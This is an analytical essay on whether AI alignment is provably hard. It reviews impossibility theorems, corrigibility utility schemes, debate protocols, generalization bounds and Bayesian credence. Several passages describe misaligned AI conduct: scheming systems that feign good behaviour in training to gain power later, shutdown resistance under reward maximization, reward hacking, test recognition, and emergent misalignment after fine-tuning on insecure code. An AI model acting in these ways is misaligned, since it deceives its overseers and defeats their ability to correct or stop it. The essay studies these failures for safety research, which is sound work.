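One way to get a guarantee is to filter a system's outputs. The judge evaluates each answer the system computes, and if the judge rejects it, the filtered system returns a stock reply that the judge accepts. As long as the original system always stops, the filtered one never gives an output that the judge would reject, even if nobody understands how the original works. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always stops because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. In principle, developers could also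 check such a network by trying every input, but there are usually far too many.

The filter moves most of the difficulty into the judge, which someone has to write and which has to run every time the system is used. If the judge is too strict, the system will mostly give stock replies and won't be useful enough to count as a solution. An agent may also call a language model in a loop that isn't guaranteed to end, and a judge that evaluates single outputs doesn't evaluate their combined effect. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps, which guarantees that it stops but reduces what it can do.

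Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but objects that the result doesn't extend to all finite systems. The objection uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. So no general procedure can decide which safety properties hold on every possible configuration of hardware. But the theorem again rules out only a method that works for every sentence. Some sentences are easy to prove for all finite structures at once, and a developer needs to prove only the one that describes the system in question.

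### Systems that rewrite themselves

A safety check may no longer apply after a system modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the next modification will change its status as safe or unsafe. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies because keeping the same status under the rule is itself a property of a program's behaviour.

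An algorithm can sometimes certify lasting safety for a system whose behaviour never stops changing, although Gumbau Mezquita infers that the behaviour must have stopped changing first. Suppose a program is safe if it always outputs an even number, and the rule for changing programs adds 2 to every output, unless the program's output for input 0 is 0, in which case it adds 1 to every output. The theorem applies, because the rule turns the safe program that always outputs 0 into an unsafe one that always outputs 1. But a program that starts by always outputting 2 will change to 4, then 6, then 8, and so on without end, and it is easy to prove that it will always be safe. Gumbau Mezquita is more cautious in the paper's closing pages, and treats it as an empirical question whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe without the checker detecting it.

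Developers could also require a system to supply a proof of safety before each change. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the checker can be simple even if the system is not. Gumbau Mezquita counts this as a sacrifice, because the system would have to give up safe actions whose proofs are too long. No one knows how much usefulness it would lose, but a world could still count as easy if the loss were small.

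A related argument concerns AI systems that oversee other AI systems, as at levels 4 and 5 of Martin's scale. According to Gumbau Mezquita, an overseer weaker than the system it watches has blind spots, and somebody must also certify any overseer strong enough to have none. Adding another overseer only moves the problem up a level. This excludes a world where a stack of overseers gives an unconditional guarantee, but still allows one where uncertified overseers catch nearly all serious misbehaviour, which is what proponents of scalable oversight need.

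### Learning what people want

Even a perfect checker needs a standard to check against, and two kinds of theorem limit how developers can get one.

The first limit is on learning preferences from behaviour. Suppose that Ann always takes tea when she could have coffee. Perhaps she prefers tea and chooses what she prefers, or perhaps she prefers coffee and reliably chooses what she likes less. If we reverse both her preferences and the way she makes decisions, her behaviour stays the same, so we can't tell the two explanations apart by observing her more. We reject the second explanation as silly because of what we already assume about people. Brcic and Yampolskiy report a result that even favouring simpler explanations isn't enough to separate preferences from decision-making.

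This result excludes an easy world in which an AI learns what people want by observation alone. The result is not an obstacle if developers can supply a good enough assumption about how people choose, for example that people usually pick what they prefer but make certain known kinds of mistakes.

Trade-offs arise when several people's wishes count. Suppose three voters rank three policies as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. An AI therefore can't serve a society by following a group ranking that meets all of them. The theorem doesn't rule out an AI that serves one user, or one that serves a group that agrees to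 drop one of the conditions.

*Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) makes a similar claim about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers want this training to represent diverse human values closely, to need a feasible amount of data and computation, and to withstand adversarial inputs and changes of circumstance. The paper argues that no system can achieve all three. If that is correct, it excludes worlds where people achieve all three to the paper's demanding standard, which includes an error in representation of at most 0.01. Worlds where a looser standard is good enough remain possible.

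### The cost of agreeing on many values

Intractability results can apply to tasks that are possible, and they set a minimum on the resources those tasks require. They bear directly on alignment difficulty because it is also a minimum on required resources.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of D states, which might be all the conversations a chatbot could have. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, send each other messages, and update their beliefs. They succeed if, with high probability, any two agents' expected scores on every objective differ by at most a tolerance ε. Nayebi assumes the agents are perfectly rational,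 with unlimited computing power and error-free messages. If alignment is hard for them, it should be at least as hard for real people and machines facing the same problem.

Nayebi proves that for some objectives, states and starting beliefs, every method of communication needs Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits, where Ω means that the number of bits grows at least this fast, up to a constant factor. The log(1/ε) factor arises because specifying a number between 0 and 1 to within ε means distinguishing about 1/ε possibilities, which takes about log₂(1/ε) bits. If the M objectives are unrelated, agreeing on one doesn't help with the others, so the number of bits is multiplied by M. The N² factor reflects the number of pairs of agents.

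For one person and one AI with 1,000 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives 1,000 × 2² × log₂(100), or about 27,000 bits, ignoring the constant. That is a trivial amount, roughly the information in a page of plain text. With 2¹⁰⁰ objectives, or about 10³⁰, the formula gives more than 10³¹ bits, which is infeasible. The number of objectives could get that large if each state of a complicated world needed its own objective.

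The bound excludes a world in which people can easily align an AI with any list of values, however long or unrelated. It allows worlds where a short list is enough, and worlds where a long list follows from a few principles. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but the theorem establishes only that some sets of objectives are hard to encode. His conclusion also requires human values to be extremely numerous and largely unrelated. In advising people to agree on a small set of values, Nayebi assumes that a small set could be good enough.

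A stronger bound depends on the number of states, D. It applies to methods in which each bit of a message can change the likelihoods only by a limited factor and the agents first establish shared starting beliefs by a particular procedure. With these methods, some cases with N agents and M objectives need Ω(MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)]) bits, where ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are. For a fixed ν, the number of bits grows as MN²D. A hundred yes-or-no facts are enough to produce 2¹⁰⁰ states. With that many states, two agents, one objective and ν = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10²⁹ bits. Methods outside this class might need fewer bits.

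Nayebi gives an exponential bound for agents with limited computing power, which learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples. If their beliefs differ only about a state with probability ν, they need about 1/ν samples to encounter it. Nayebi constructs a case with D states in which ν is about e⁻ᴰ, so the agents need about eᴰ samples. For 100 states, that is nearly 3 × 10⁴³. The bound applies to one family of sampling methods, in a case designed to defeat them.

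Nayebi infers from these bounds that reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by exploiting flaws in its objective, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The bound on sampling supports a weaker claim, that sampling sometimes misses a rare state. Reward hacking also requires the system to reach such a state and gain from it. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, a state with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ can change an average score by at most 10⁻⁴³. Missing it matters only if good behaviour is required in every state, or if the state later becomes much more likely. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the states where failure would be most dangerous.

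### Whether pretraining supplies the bits

Developers train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text before they train it to follow instructions. One objection to a pessimistic reading of Nayebi's bounds is that this pretraining supplies most of the necessary bits with little extra effort. Human values may be complex, but if people's writing reveals nearly all of them, developers need to add only a little information to identify the right part of what the model has already learned.

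Nayebi replies that the bound applies no matter where the bits are supplied. A pointer is a compressed index into a large space of hypotheses, and constructing it requires resolving the same ambiguity among the M objectives during pretraining.

This is right about the total number of bits, but the objection was about how much extra work it takes to obtain them. Thirty trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, contain roughly 10¹⁵ bits. With two agents and a tolerance of 0.01, each objective requires about 27 bits, so if all 10¹⁵ bits were relevant, they would cover nearly 40 trillion objectives. Developers need pretraining to make the system useful anyway, so obtaining these bits adds no work for alignment. The objection therefore succeeds for thousands or even billions of objectives, provided that the text contains the information, but it fails for 2¹⁰⁰ objectives, which would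 require more than 10¹⁶ times as many bits as pretraining supplies.

Pretraining might also reduce the communication needed when there are many states, by bringing the AI's starting beliefs closer to people's. An earlier version of the paper, Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's result that two agents who start with the same beliefs can reach agreement in about 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of the number of states. Here δ is the permitted chance of failure. If δ and ε are both 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages. But in the worst case, beliefs that are only similar don't help much. With 2¹⁰⁰ states, two agents and one objective, ν would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ to keep the term Dν within a limit of 10¹⁵ bits.

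### "The Alignment Trap"

Yao combines several kinds of impossibility result to argue for a much stronger conclusion than Nayebi's, that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao argues that safe policies have measure zero, that verifying safety is computationally intractable, that the necessary data about rare disasters cannot be obtained, that safety rules contain more information than any feasible network can store, and that training for capability tends to work against safety.

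These arguments rest on the assumptions that systems can implement any yes-or-no rule on a given finite set of inputs, and that a system counts as safe only if somebody has proved that it causes no catastrophe on any input. Two further assumptions are that a higher error rate never means a lower risk, and that society's tolerance for error approaches zero as systems become more capable.

The argument depends heavily on the last assumption, which Yao supports with a theorem. According to the theorem, the permitted error rate must approach zero if the acceptable probability of catastrophe keeps falling as capability grows and the actual probability never falls as the error rate rises. Both conditions are too weak. The acceptable probability could keep falling without approaching zero, as 0.01 + 1/C does when C grows. Yao's proof sketch addresses this by adding that potential damage grows without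 limit, but the second condition is still too weak. Suppose that backup systems prevent every catastrophe as long as the error rate is at most 1%. The actual probability of catastrophe is then zero up to that rate and rises beyond it, which satisfies the condition. An error rate of 1% therefore remains acceptable however close to zero society requires the probability to be. Yao's definitions allow for this, because they count any harmful output as an error but only severe harm as a catastrophe.

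Yao claims that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" has evidence that is quick to check. Safety qualifies because one harmful output is enough to show that a system is unsafe. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Proofs of this sort typically construct a system that misbehaves exactly when its input solves some puzzle, so certifying the system means proving that the puzzle has no solution. If P = NP, as in Impagliazzo's Algorithmica, then coNP problems are easy too. So Yao's result excludes a world with fast, exact verification of every system only if P ≠ NP. Even then, it doesn't exclude worlds where the systems people actually build are easy to verify.

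Yao also claims that, under general conditions, any impossibility result for zero error carries over to small positive errors. Those conditions would have to exclude some very simple cases. If you pick a number at random between 0 and 1, the chance of getting exactly 0.5 is zero, but the chance of getting within 0.01 of it is 2%. Similarly, perfectly safe policies can have measure zero while the policies that are safe enough take up a substantial share of the space.

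If P ≠ NP, Yao's assumptions support the claim that no fast method can certify every flexible system as perfectly safe. Yao also presents a stronger claim as a direct consequence, that no system can be both an AI and safety-critical, but the assumptions do not support it.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Most of these theorems concern a worst case, a guarantee that covers every system, or an error rate of exactly zero. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results rule out "100%-guarantees" of security. They also point out that it can take very little to violate such a guarantee. One proof that humans can't control a superior intelligence relies on self-referential commands like "disobey this order". They observe that the same proof would show that nobody can control a human being, or even themselves.

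A worst-case theorem can be true and still make little practical difference. In Impagliazzo's Heuristica, hard problems exist but are so difficult to find that people rarely encounter one. An alignment researcher could hope for a similar world, in which some AI systems are impossible to check but training almost never produces them.

Statistical testing avoids the theorems because it provides a weaker guarantee. Suppose developers draw test inputs at random from the same source as the inputs the system will receive in use. If the system's failure rate were 0.1% or higher, the chance of it passing 4,603 tests in a row would be less than 1%. Passing them is therefore good evidence of a lower failure rate, and developers don't need to know how the system works to draw this conclusion. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the level that Yao treats as a requirement, the same confidence takes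 about 4.6 billion tests without a failure. That may be practical when a program can grade the answers, but not when each test needs a human expert.

Testing depends on the test inputs resembling the inputs in use. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any finite set of test inputs chosen in advance, there is a system that passes but misbehaves elsewhere. The proof constructs a system that behaves well on the chosen inputs and badly on all others. Gumbau Mezquita doesn't claim that such a system is likely to arise by accident. If the tests are random, a system that misbehaves on most inputs will fail them, but one that can recognize a test may still pass.

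How much the worst case matters therefore depends partly on whether anything is searching for it. In Irving's Adversaria, capable systems search for worst-case inputs, so one that would appear once in 10⁴³ random samples may appear on the first day. In Basinland nothing searches for them, so a low failure rate in testing is a much better guide to how often the system will fail in use.

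## Hard worlds that existence proofs and learning theory exclude

In a hard world, no method can achieve alignment with a feasible amount of resources, so a single counterexample rules that world out. The counterexample can be a working system or a proof that some method always succeeds within a certain resource limit.

A machine that does nothing isn't a counterexample, because alignment difficulty concerns only useful systems. A proven upper limit on the computation alignment takes also has to be low enough to matter. A proof that alignment takes at most 10⁵⁰ operations still allows a world where it takes 10⁴⁹, more than any laboratory could perform.

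### An upper bound on reaching agreement

The lower bounds on agreement in the previous section matter only if agreement is possible, so Nayebi also gives an algorithm that always reaches it. Up to a constant factor, the algorithm uses at most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where N is the number of agents, M the number of objectives, D the number of states, ε the tolerance and δ the permitted chance of failure.

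The first term arises because the agents start with different beliefs. They pass their current expected scores around a network. As long as two of them disagree, within about N messages some agent receives a surprising one and learns to distinguish states it previously couldn't. With D states, each agent can do this fewer than D times, so after about N²D messages per objective, the agents can construct a shared set of starting beliefs. The second term is the number of messages they then need to reach agreement using Scott Aaronson's method.

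For two agents, one objective and 1,000 states, with ε and δ both 0.1, the bound's two terms are 4,000 and 1.28 million messages. Computers could easily exchange that many. With 2¹⁰⁰ states, the first term alone is about 5 × 10³⁰ messages. The bound therefore excludes a world where ideal reasoners can't agree even on small problems, but we learn little from it about large ones.

The upper and lower bounds, which Nayebi describes as closely matched, match only for the restricted class of methods whose lower bound includes D, and even there only up to an added polynomial term.

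Nayebi proves that agents with limited computing power eventually agree, but the upper bound on the time this takes is exponential in D. In one example, two agents share their starting beliefs and must also be hard to distinguish from ideal reasoners. Even with very loose tolerances, the bound is a number with about 19 trillion digits. An upper bound that large excludes almost no hard worlds. It isn't evidence for a hard world either, because a faster method might exist.

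### Systems that accept correction

Agreeing on objectives doesn't make an AI act on them. A more modest target is corrigibility, which means a system lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2015, Soares and colleagues set out five requirements: the system must shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not try to cause its own shutdown, build only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

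Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that maximizing a single stream of reward can't satisfy all five requirements for corrigibility in every environment. If shutdown means zero reward from then on, a system that expects more than zero from continuing will resist being shut down. If it can replace its reward with a larger constant, it will. Nayebi instead proposes five separate utility functions, ranked by importance.

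| Rank | Utility | Score in one round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for a person's approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2 | Access to the off switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise negative |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 if any is false |
| 4 | Low impact | 0 if a range of other goals remain as achievable as before, otherwise down to −1 |
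| 5 | The task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B |

The system maximizes a weighted sum, with weights chosen so that no gain on the task can make up for a failure of deference, honesty or caution. Suppose B is 1, the impact score is always 0 or −1, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. A system that waits for approval scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, has a large impact and fails at its task. A system that acts without approval scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. So waiting is better whatever else happens. Similar comparisons show that an optimal system tells the truth and chooses the message with the least impact. It then does the task as well as these constraints allow.

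In a single round, this holds however the human behaves, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. In one of Nayebi's examples, the action is worth −2 to people and shutdown is worth −1, but a careless overseer approves everything. The guarantee that expected task utility is at least zero requires an overseer who rejects any action with a worse expected result than shutdown, and a shutdown worth at least zero on average. If shutdown is worth that much, a machine that is always off also meets this minimum. Refuting the hard world requires more, so it depends on how much useful work the system can do when every action needs approval. In an October 2025 talk, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, Nayebi suggested training a classifier to recognize actions that don't need approval, because constant waiting is inconvenient for users. A working prototype was still a goal.

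Real systems learn their utilities imperfectly. Nayebi shows that the probability of failure in a single round is at most a constant times the sum of the planning error and four times the error in the learned utility. With the weights above, the constant is 1 + 1/3 + 1, or about 2.33. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 2.33 × 0.05, or about 12%. The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem holds only if the error is bounded in every possible history. A system with a tiny average error may still have a large error in a rare situation, in which case the theorem would not apply.

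Over several rounds, the bound is still proportional to the errors, but it grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.3, meaning that the system values each round 30% as much as the one before, the bound for ten rounds multiplies the error by about 73,000, before other factors. Choosing suitable weights is enough for the proof only when the discount factor is below a threshold of at most one third. At 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning, the later rounds together can matter 99 times as much as the present one, and the proof has to rely on capping the rewards. The theorem also assumes that every successor inherits the same utilities.

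An attacker might overwrite those utilities, and no algorithm can determine for every altered system whether it will ever misbehave. Nayebi argues that checking a limited number of steps is tractable and can keep the model's weights and users' data private. The formal statement is too strong, because it requires deciding whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. An agent could guess a random solution to an NP-complete problem and misbehave only if the guess is correct. Its probability of misbehaving would be zero exactly when the problem has no solution, so a fast randomized check would give fast randomized algorithms for all NP problems, which few complexity theorists expect to exist. Statistical testing can still give good evidence that the probability is low.

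Other constructions don't depend on Nayebi's utilities. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, proved that a safety layer makes utility-maximizing agents accept changes to their goals in a large set of "non-hostile universes". *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to convert any goal into one that accepts updates. This method meets four of the five requirements and needs an extension for successors. In the older off-switch game, an agent defers because it is uncertain what people want. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out, Nayebi's approach doesn't rely on that uncertainty. Together these results make it hard to argue that an agent can't both pursue a goal and accept correction. They leave open whether training can produce a system with the required utilities.

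### Debate and the limits of supervision

In another hard world, humans cannot check what a very capable system does, so perhaps they cannot train it to do the right thing. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two systems argue for competing answers while a human decides which said the most true and useful things.

Their theorem replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, and assumes both debaters play optimally. Such a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single system's answer can settle only NP problems.

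Suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. She must also say how many there are below 2⁹⁹. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can quickly check whether it is prime. Alice can therefore win only by giving correct counts, even though the judge never counts the primes.

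Irving and colleagues described this use of complexity theory as "analogies only". For real debates, they relied on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and left experiments to test it. In their small experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

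The 2018 theorem let the honest debater use unlimited computing power, and the method for checking long computations worked only if they involved no randomness. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed both limitations. Its honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. A dishonest debater may still divide a false argument into so many steps that neither side can find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses this with a protocol in which the honest side needs about as much computing power as its opponent. The result assumes that arguments are stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimated probabilities of their steps don't change the conclusion.

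The judge's time also costs money. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how few bits of a debate a judge has to read. In one protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one faulty step. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it. For a computation with 2³⁰ steps, about a billion, that comes to 30 + 1 + 2 = 33 bits. More generally, they prove that for any question an efficient debate can decide, the judge only has to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's size. They again assume all-powerful debaters, and in the example Alice still has to write out all billion results.

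These theorems exclude a world where supervisors can never get reliable answers to formally defined questions they couldn't check alone. Nayebi observes that debate depends critically on exact verification by a correct and unbiased judge, so extending the result to people requires a judge who doesn't make mistakes. In the 33-bit protocol, the outcome depends on one check, so a dishonest Alice would try to put her error in a step the judge is likely to misread. Training must also find nearly optimal play, which no theorem about the game itself guarantees.

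### What a finite sample guarantees

Nayebi describes what remains after the corrigibility theorem as the ordinary machine learning task of "data coverage and generalization". Learning theory has a standard guarantee for this task. Suppose a learner sees n examples drawn independently from one source and chooses a rule from a finite set H. Each rule is either right or wrong on any given input. A rule's training error is the fraction of the n examples it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it is wrong on a new input from the same source.

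For one rule chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than t. The limit is e^(−2nt²). But a learner chooses its rule after seeing the examples, and may choose one that did well by luck. The chance that any of the |H| rules is this misleading is at most the sum of their separate chances, |H|e^(−2nt²). Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

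true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

If 1,000 bits are enough to specify any rule in H, then |H| = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and ln|H| is about 693. With δ = 0.01 and 100,000 examples, the gap is √(697.8/200,000), or about 6%. Except for a 1% chance of an unlucky sample, this excludes a world in which a learner fits that many examples perfectly but usually fails on new ones from the same source.

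A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can be in 2^(16 billion) states, so ln|H| is about 11 billion. With a billion examples, the bound on the gap is about 2.4. Error rates can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. Lowering it to 6% would take about 1.5 trillion independent examples.

The calculation treats all 2^(16 billion) states alike. A more flexible version of the bound gives each rule h a weight P(h) before any data is seen, with weights that add up to at most 1. Instead of dividing δ equally, it allows each rule a chance δP(h) of being misleading. The same derivation gives a gap of √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)). If the huge network learns a rule with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, then 100,000 examples again give a gap of 6%. The gap therefore depends on how much weight the learned rule had in advance, which the number of parameters alone doesn't determine.

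Both versions apply only to new inputs from the same source as the training examples. The hard worlds that people fear mostly involve other inputs, such as a system's first real opportunity to disable its oversight. If no training example resembles that situation, a system can have a true error of zero by the theorem's definition and still misbehave when the situation first arises. The bound also limits only the average error, whereas the corrigibility theorem needs a limit on the error in every history.

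### The bias towards simple functions

Many functions can fit the same training data, and how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs depends on which one it learns. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) investigated whether the function learned depends mainly on the training method, usually a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), or on the network itself. They trained networks many times from random starting points until each fitted the training data perfectly, and recorded how often each set of answers on test inputs came up. They then estimated how often the same answers would come up among networks with random weights that happened to fit the training data.

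In experiments with handwritten digits, neural networks learned from 10,000 images and then sorted 100 others into two classes. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 images, but training strongly favoured a small number of labellings with few errors. Over many orders of magnitude, how often training produced a labelling closely matched the share of weight settings that produce it. So, to a first approximation, SGD picks functions in proportion to that share.

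A network with random weights is far more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complex one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied functions that give a yes or no for each combination of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. They measured a function's complexity by how well its table of answers could be compressed. The probability that a network with a standard kind of random starting weights computed a function fell roughly exponentially with that complexity.

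The strength of this bias matters because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. About 2ᴷ functions need K bits to describe. If each has a probability near 2⁻ᴷ, the functions at each level of complexity have about the same total probability. With a slightly weaker bias of 2^(−0.9K), the total at K = 100 would be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the total at K = 0. The researchers weakened the bias by increasing the spread of the starting weights. The altered networks could still fit the training data but generalized much worse on simple targets. Networks with the usual bias did well on simple targets and badly on complex ones, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorem.

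### Counting the goals that fit

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a counting argument for a hard world. A schemer is a system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. A system that behaves well because it wants what its developers want must have a fairly specific goal, but almost any long-term goal could lead a schemer to behave equally well, because good behaviour keeps it from being changed or shut down. If many more schemers than well-meaning systems fit the training data, training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith thinks that the many ways to be a schemer justify taking the possibility seriously, even without a precise count, unless there is some reason training would avoid them.

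Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize at all. Suppose a network learns the correct answers for 64 of the 128 input combinations of a seven-input function. Then 2⁶⁴ functions fit, but only about 83 million of them, or one in 220 billion, make at most six mistakes on the other 64 combinations. If training were equally likely to pick any function that fits, the network would almost never do this well, yet ordinary networks do whenever the target is simple enough.

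This refutes any argument that gives every function equal weight, but it doesn't show that the goals people want are the likely ones. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic objected that a counting argument should count a network's parameter settings, or weight functions by simplicity, instead of counting all functions equally. On that view, the important comparison is between the simplest good goal and the simplest bad one. If two goals fit the training data equally well and one takes ten more bits to describe, a bias of 2⁻ᴷ makes the longer one 1,024 times less likely. But nobody knows how many bits a large network needs to represent "do what the developers want", compared with "do whatever scores well", so the simplicity bias could favour either.

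Later experiments suggest that it can favour the bad one. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for a computer security class.

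*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) investigates why models trained on bad medical advice tend to become harmful in general, when they could fit the data by giving bad advice only about medicine. To get the narrow behaviour, the researchers had to penalize changes in the model's behaviour on other topics. The general solution fitted the data better for the same size of change to the weights, and noise disrupted it less.

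These results are evidence against predicting behaviour by counting the functions that fit the training data, and against assuming that a preference for simple solutions favours safe ones. Good behaviour might spread from narrow examples in the same way, which would make an easy world more likely. But the models in these experiments learned openly bad behaviour from bad examples, so the results don't measure how often training on good examples produces a system that only pretends to be good.

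### Theorems and observed regularities

The generalization bound is a theorem, so it holds in every possible world for any learner whose examples are drawn independently from one source. Whether a laboratory's data meet this condition can differ between worlds. Data containing documents copied from one another do not meet it, because those documents are not independent.

The simplicity bias is partly mathematical, because the share of a network's weight settings that compute a given function couldn't have been different. Researchers usually estimate that share by sampling, because there are too many settings to check. They have observed that SGD finds functions in proportion to these shares, but nobody has proved this for every large network and dataset. Whether the bias helps is contingent, because it also depends on the tasks people face and the data they supply.

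A regularity of this kind can make a hard world less credible but, unlike a proof, can't exclude it. How much less credible depends on how closely the systems people build resemble those researchers have tested. The resemblance is weakest for systems more capable than their overseers.

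## The view that an impossible world deserves credence zero

Evidence can lower a researcher's credence in a hard world only if that credence starts above 0. Orthodox Bayesianism is the theory that credences should obey the axioms of probability and change only in response to evidence. Under this theory, if the hard world is mathematically impossible, the researcher's credence in it should be 0 from the start. Nobody can meet this requirement for every mathematical question, but Dogramaci reports that many Bayesians think it correctly describes an ideally rational person.

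Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, defends this position by arguing that omniscience is part of reasoning perfectly. On his view, a person with a 40% credence in an impossible world falls short of ideal rationality, even if no human being could do better. He rejects the more relaxed view that omniscience is a harmless side effect of the mathematics, like the fractions of an animal that appear when an ecologist's model treats a population as a continuous quantity.

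### The betting argument

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if some mathematical statement is true and nothing if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in the statement should regard $40 as a fair price, whether buying or selling. If the statement is false, it is false in every possible world, so a buyer loses $40 in all of them. If it is true, a seller receives $40 and pays out $100, losing $60 in every possible world. Only a credence of 0 in a falsehood, or 1 in a truth, avoids a guaranteed loss of this kind.

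By contrast, someone who buys a $40 ticket on a coin landing heads loses $40 in the worlds where the coin lands tails but gains $60 in the worlds where it lands heads, so the purchase doesn't reveal a fault in their credences.

One objection is that nobody can exploit the buyer without knowing whether the statement is true. Defenders answer that the seller only illustrates the fault, and that the loss follows from the buyer's credence whoever sells the ticket. But someone who bets on heads after the coin has landed tails, unseen, is also certain to lose, and nobody calls that irrational. Defenders therefore need a reason to treat losses that could be discovered by reasoning alone as worse than losses that could be discovered only by observation. Under Hacking's weaker norm, people are at fault only for losses they already know how to detect.

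### The accuracy argument

A similar argument appeals to accuracy instead of money. Dogramaci describes it as very popular and credits it to James Joyce (1998) and Richard Pettigrew (2016). We can measure a credence's error as its squared distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. A credence of 0.6 in a mathematical truth has an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and a credence of 1 has an error of 0. Since the statement is true in every possible world, the credence of 1 is more accurate in all of them.

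No other credence has this advantage over a credence of 0.6 that a coin will land heads. The error is 0.16 if the coin lands heads and 0.36 if it lands tails, and changing the credence to reduce one error increases the other.

The same method supports the other axioms of probability, so it is hard to accept them on this basis while rejecting omniscience. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that the coin will land heads and 0.6 that it won't. Their total error is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 however it lands. With a credence of 0.5 in each, the total would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, again however it lands.

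Someone with a credence of 0.4 that alignment is hard, as a matter of mathematics, learns from this argument that a better credence exists, but not whether it is 0 (if alignment is easy) or 1 (if it is hard). By her own estimate, keeping her credence at 0.4 has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, compared with 0.40 for moving to 0 and 0.60 for moving to 1, so she expects to do best by staying where she is. These averages do give weight to an outcome that could never happen, as an orthodox Bayesian will object, but she has no other way to compare her options.

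### Why mathematics is treated differently from other facts

The philosopher Richard Foley objected that if knowing every logical truth is an ideal, then so is knowing every other truth. An ideal reasoner would then know how every coin lands, and would have no use for credences between 0 and 1.

Smithies answers with an example from David Christensen. Kelly has noticed a grizzly cub nearby and knows that being near one is dangerous, but she fails to connect the two facts. Cherry also knows that being near a cub is dangerous, but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, yet only Kelly has reasoned badly. According to Christensen, a reasoner who eliminated all mistakes like Kelly's would in the limit be logically omniscient. Such a reasoner could still lack empirical knowledge, such as where the bears are.

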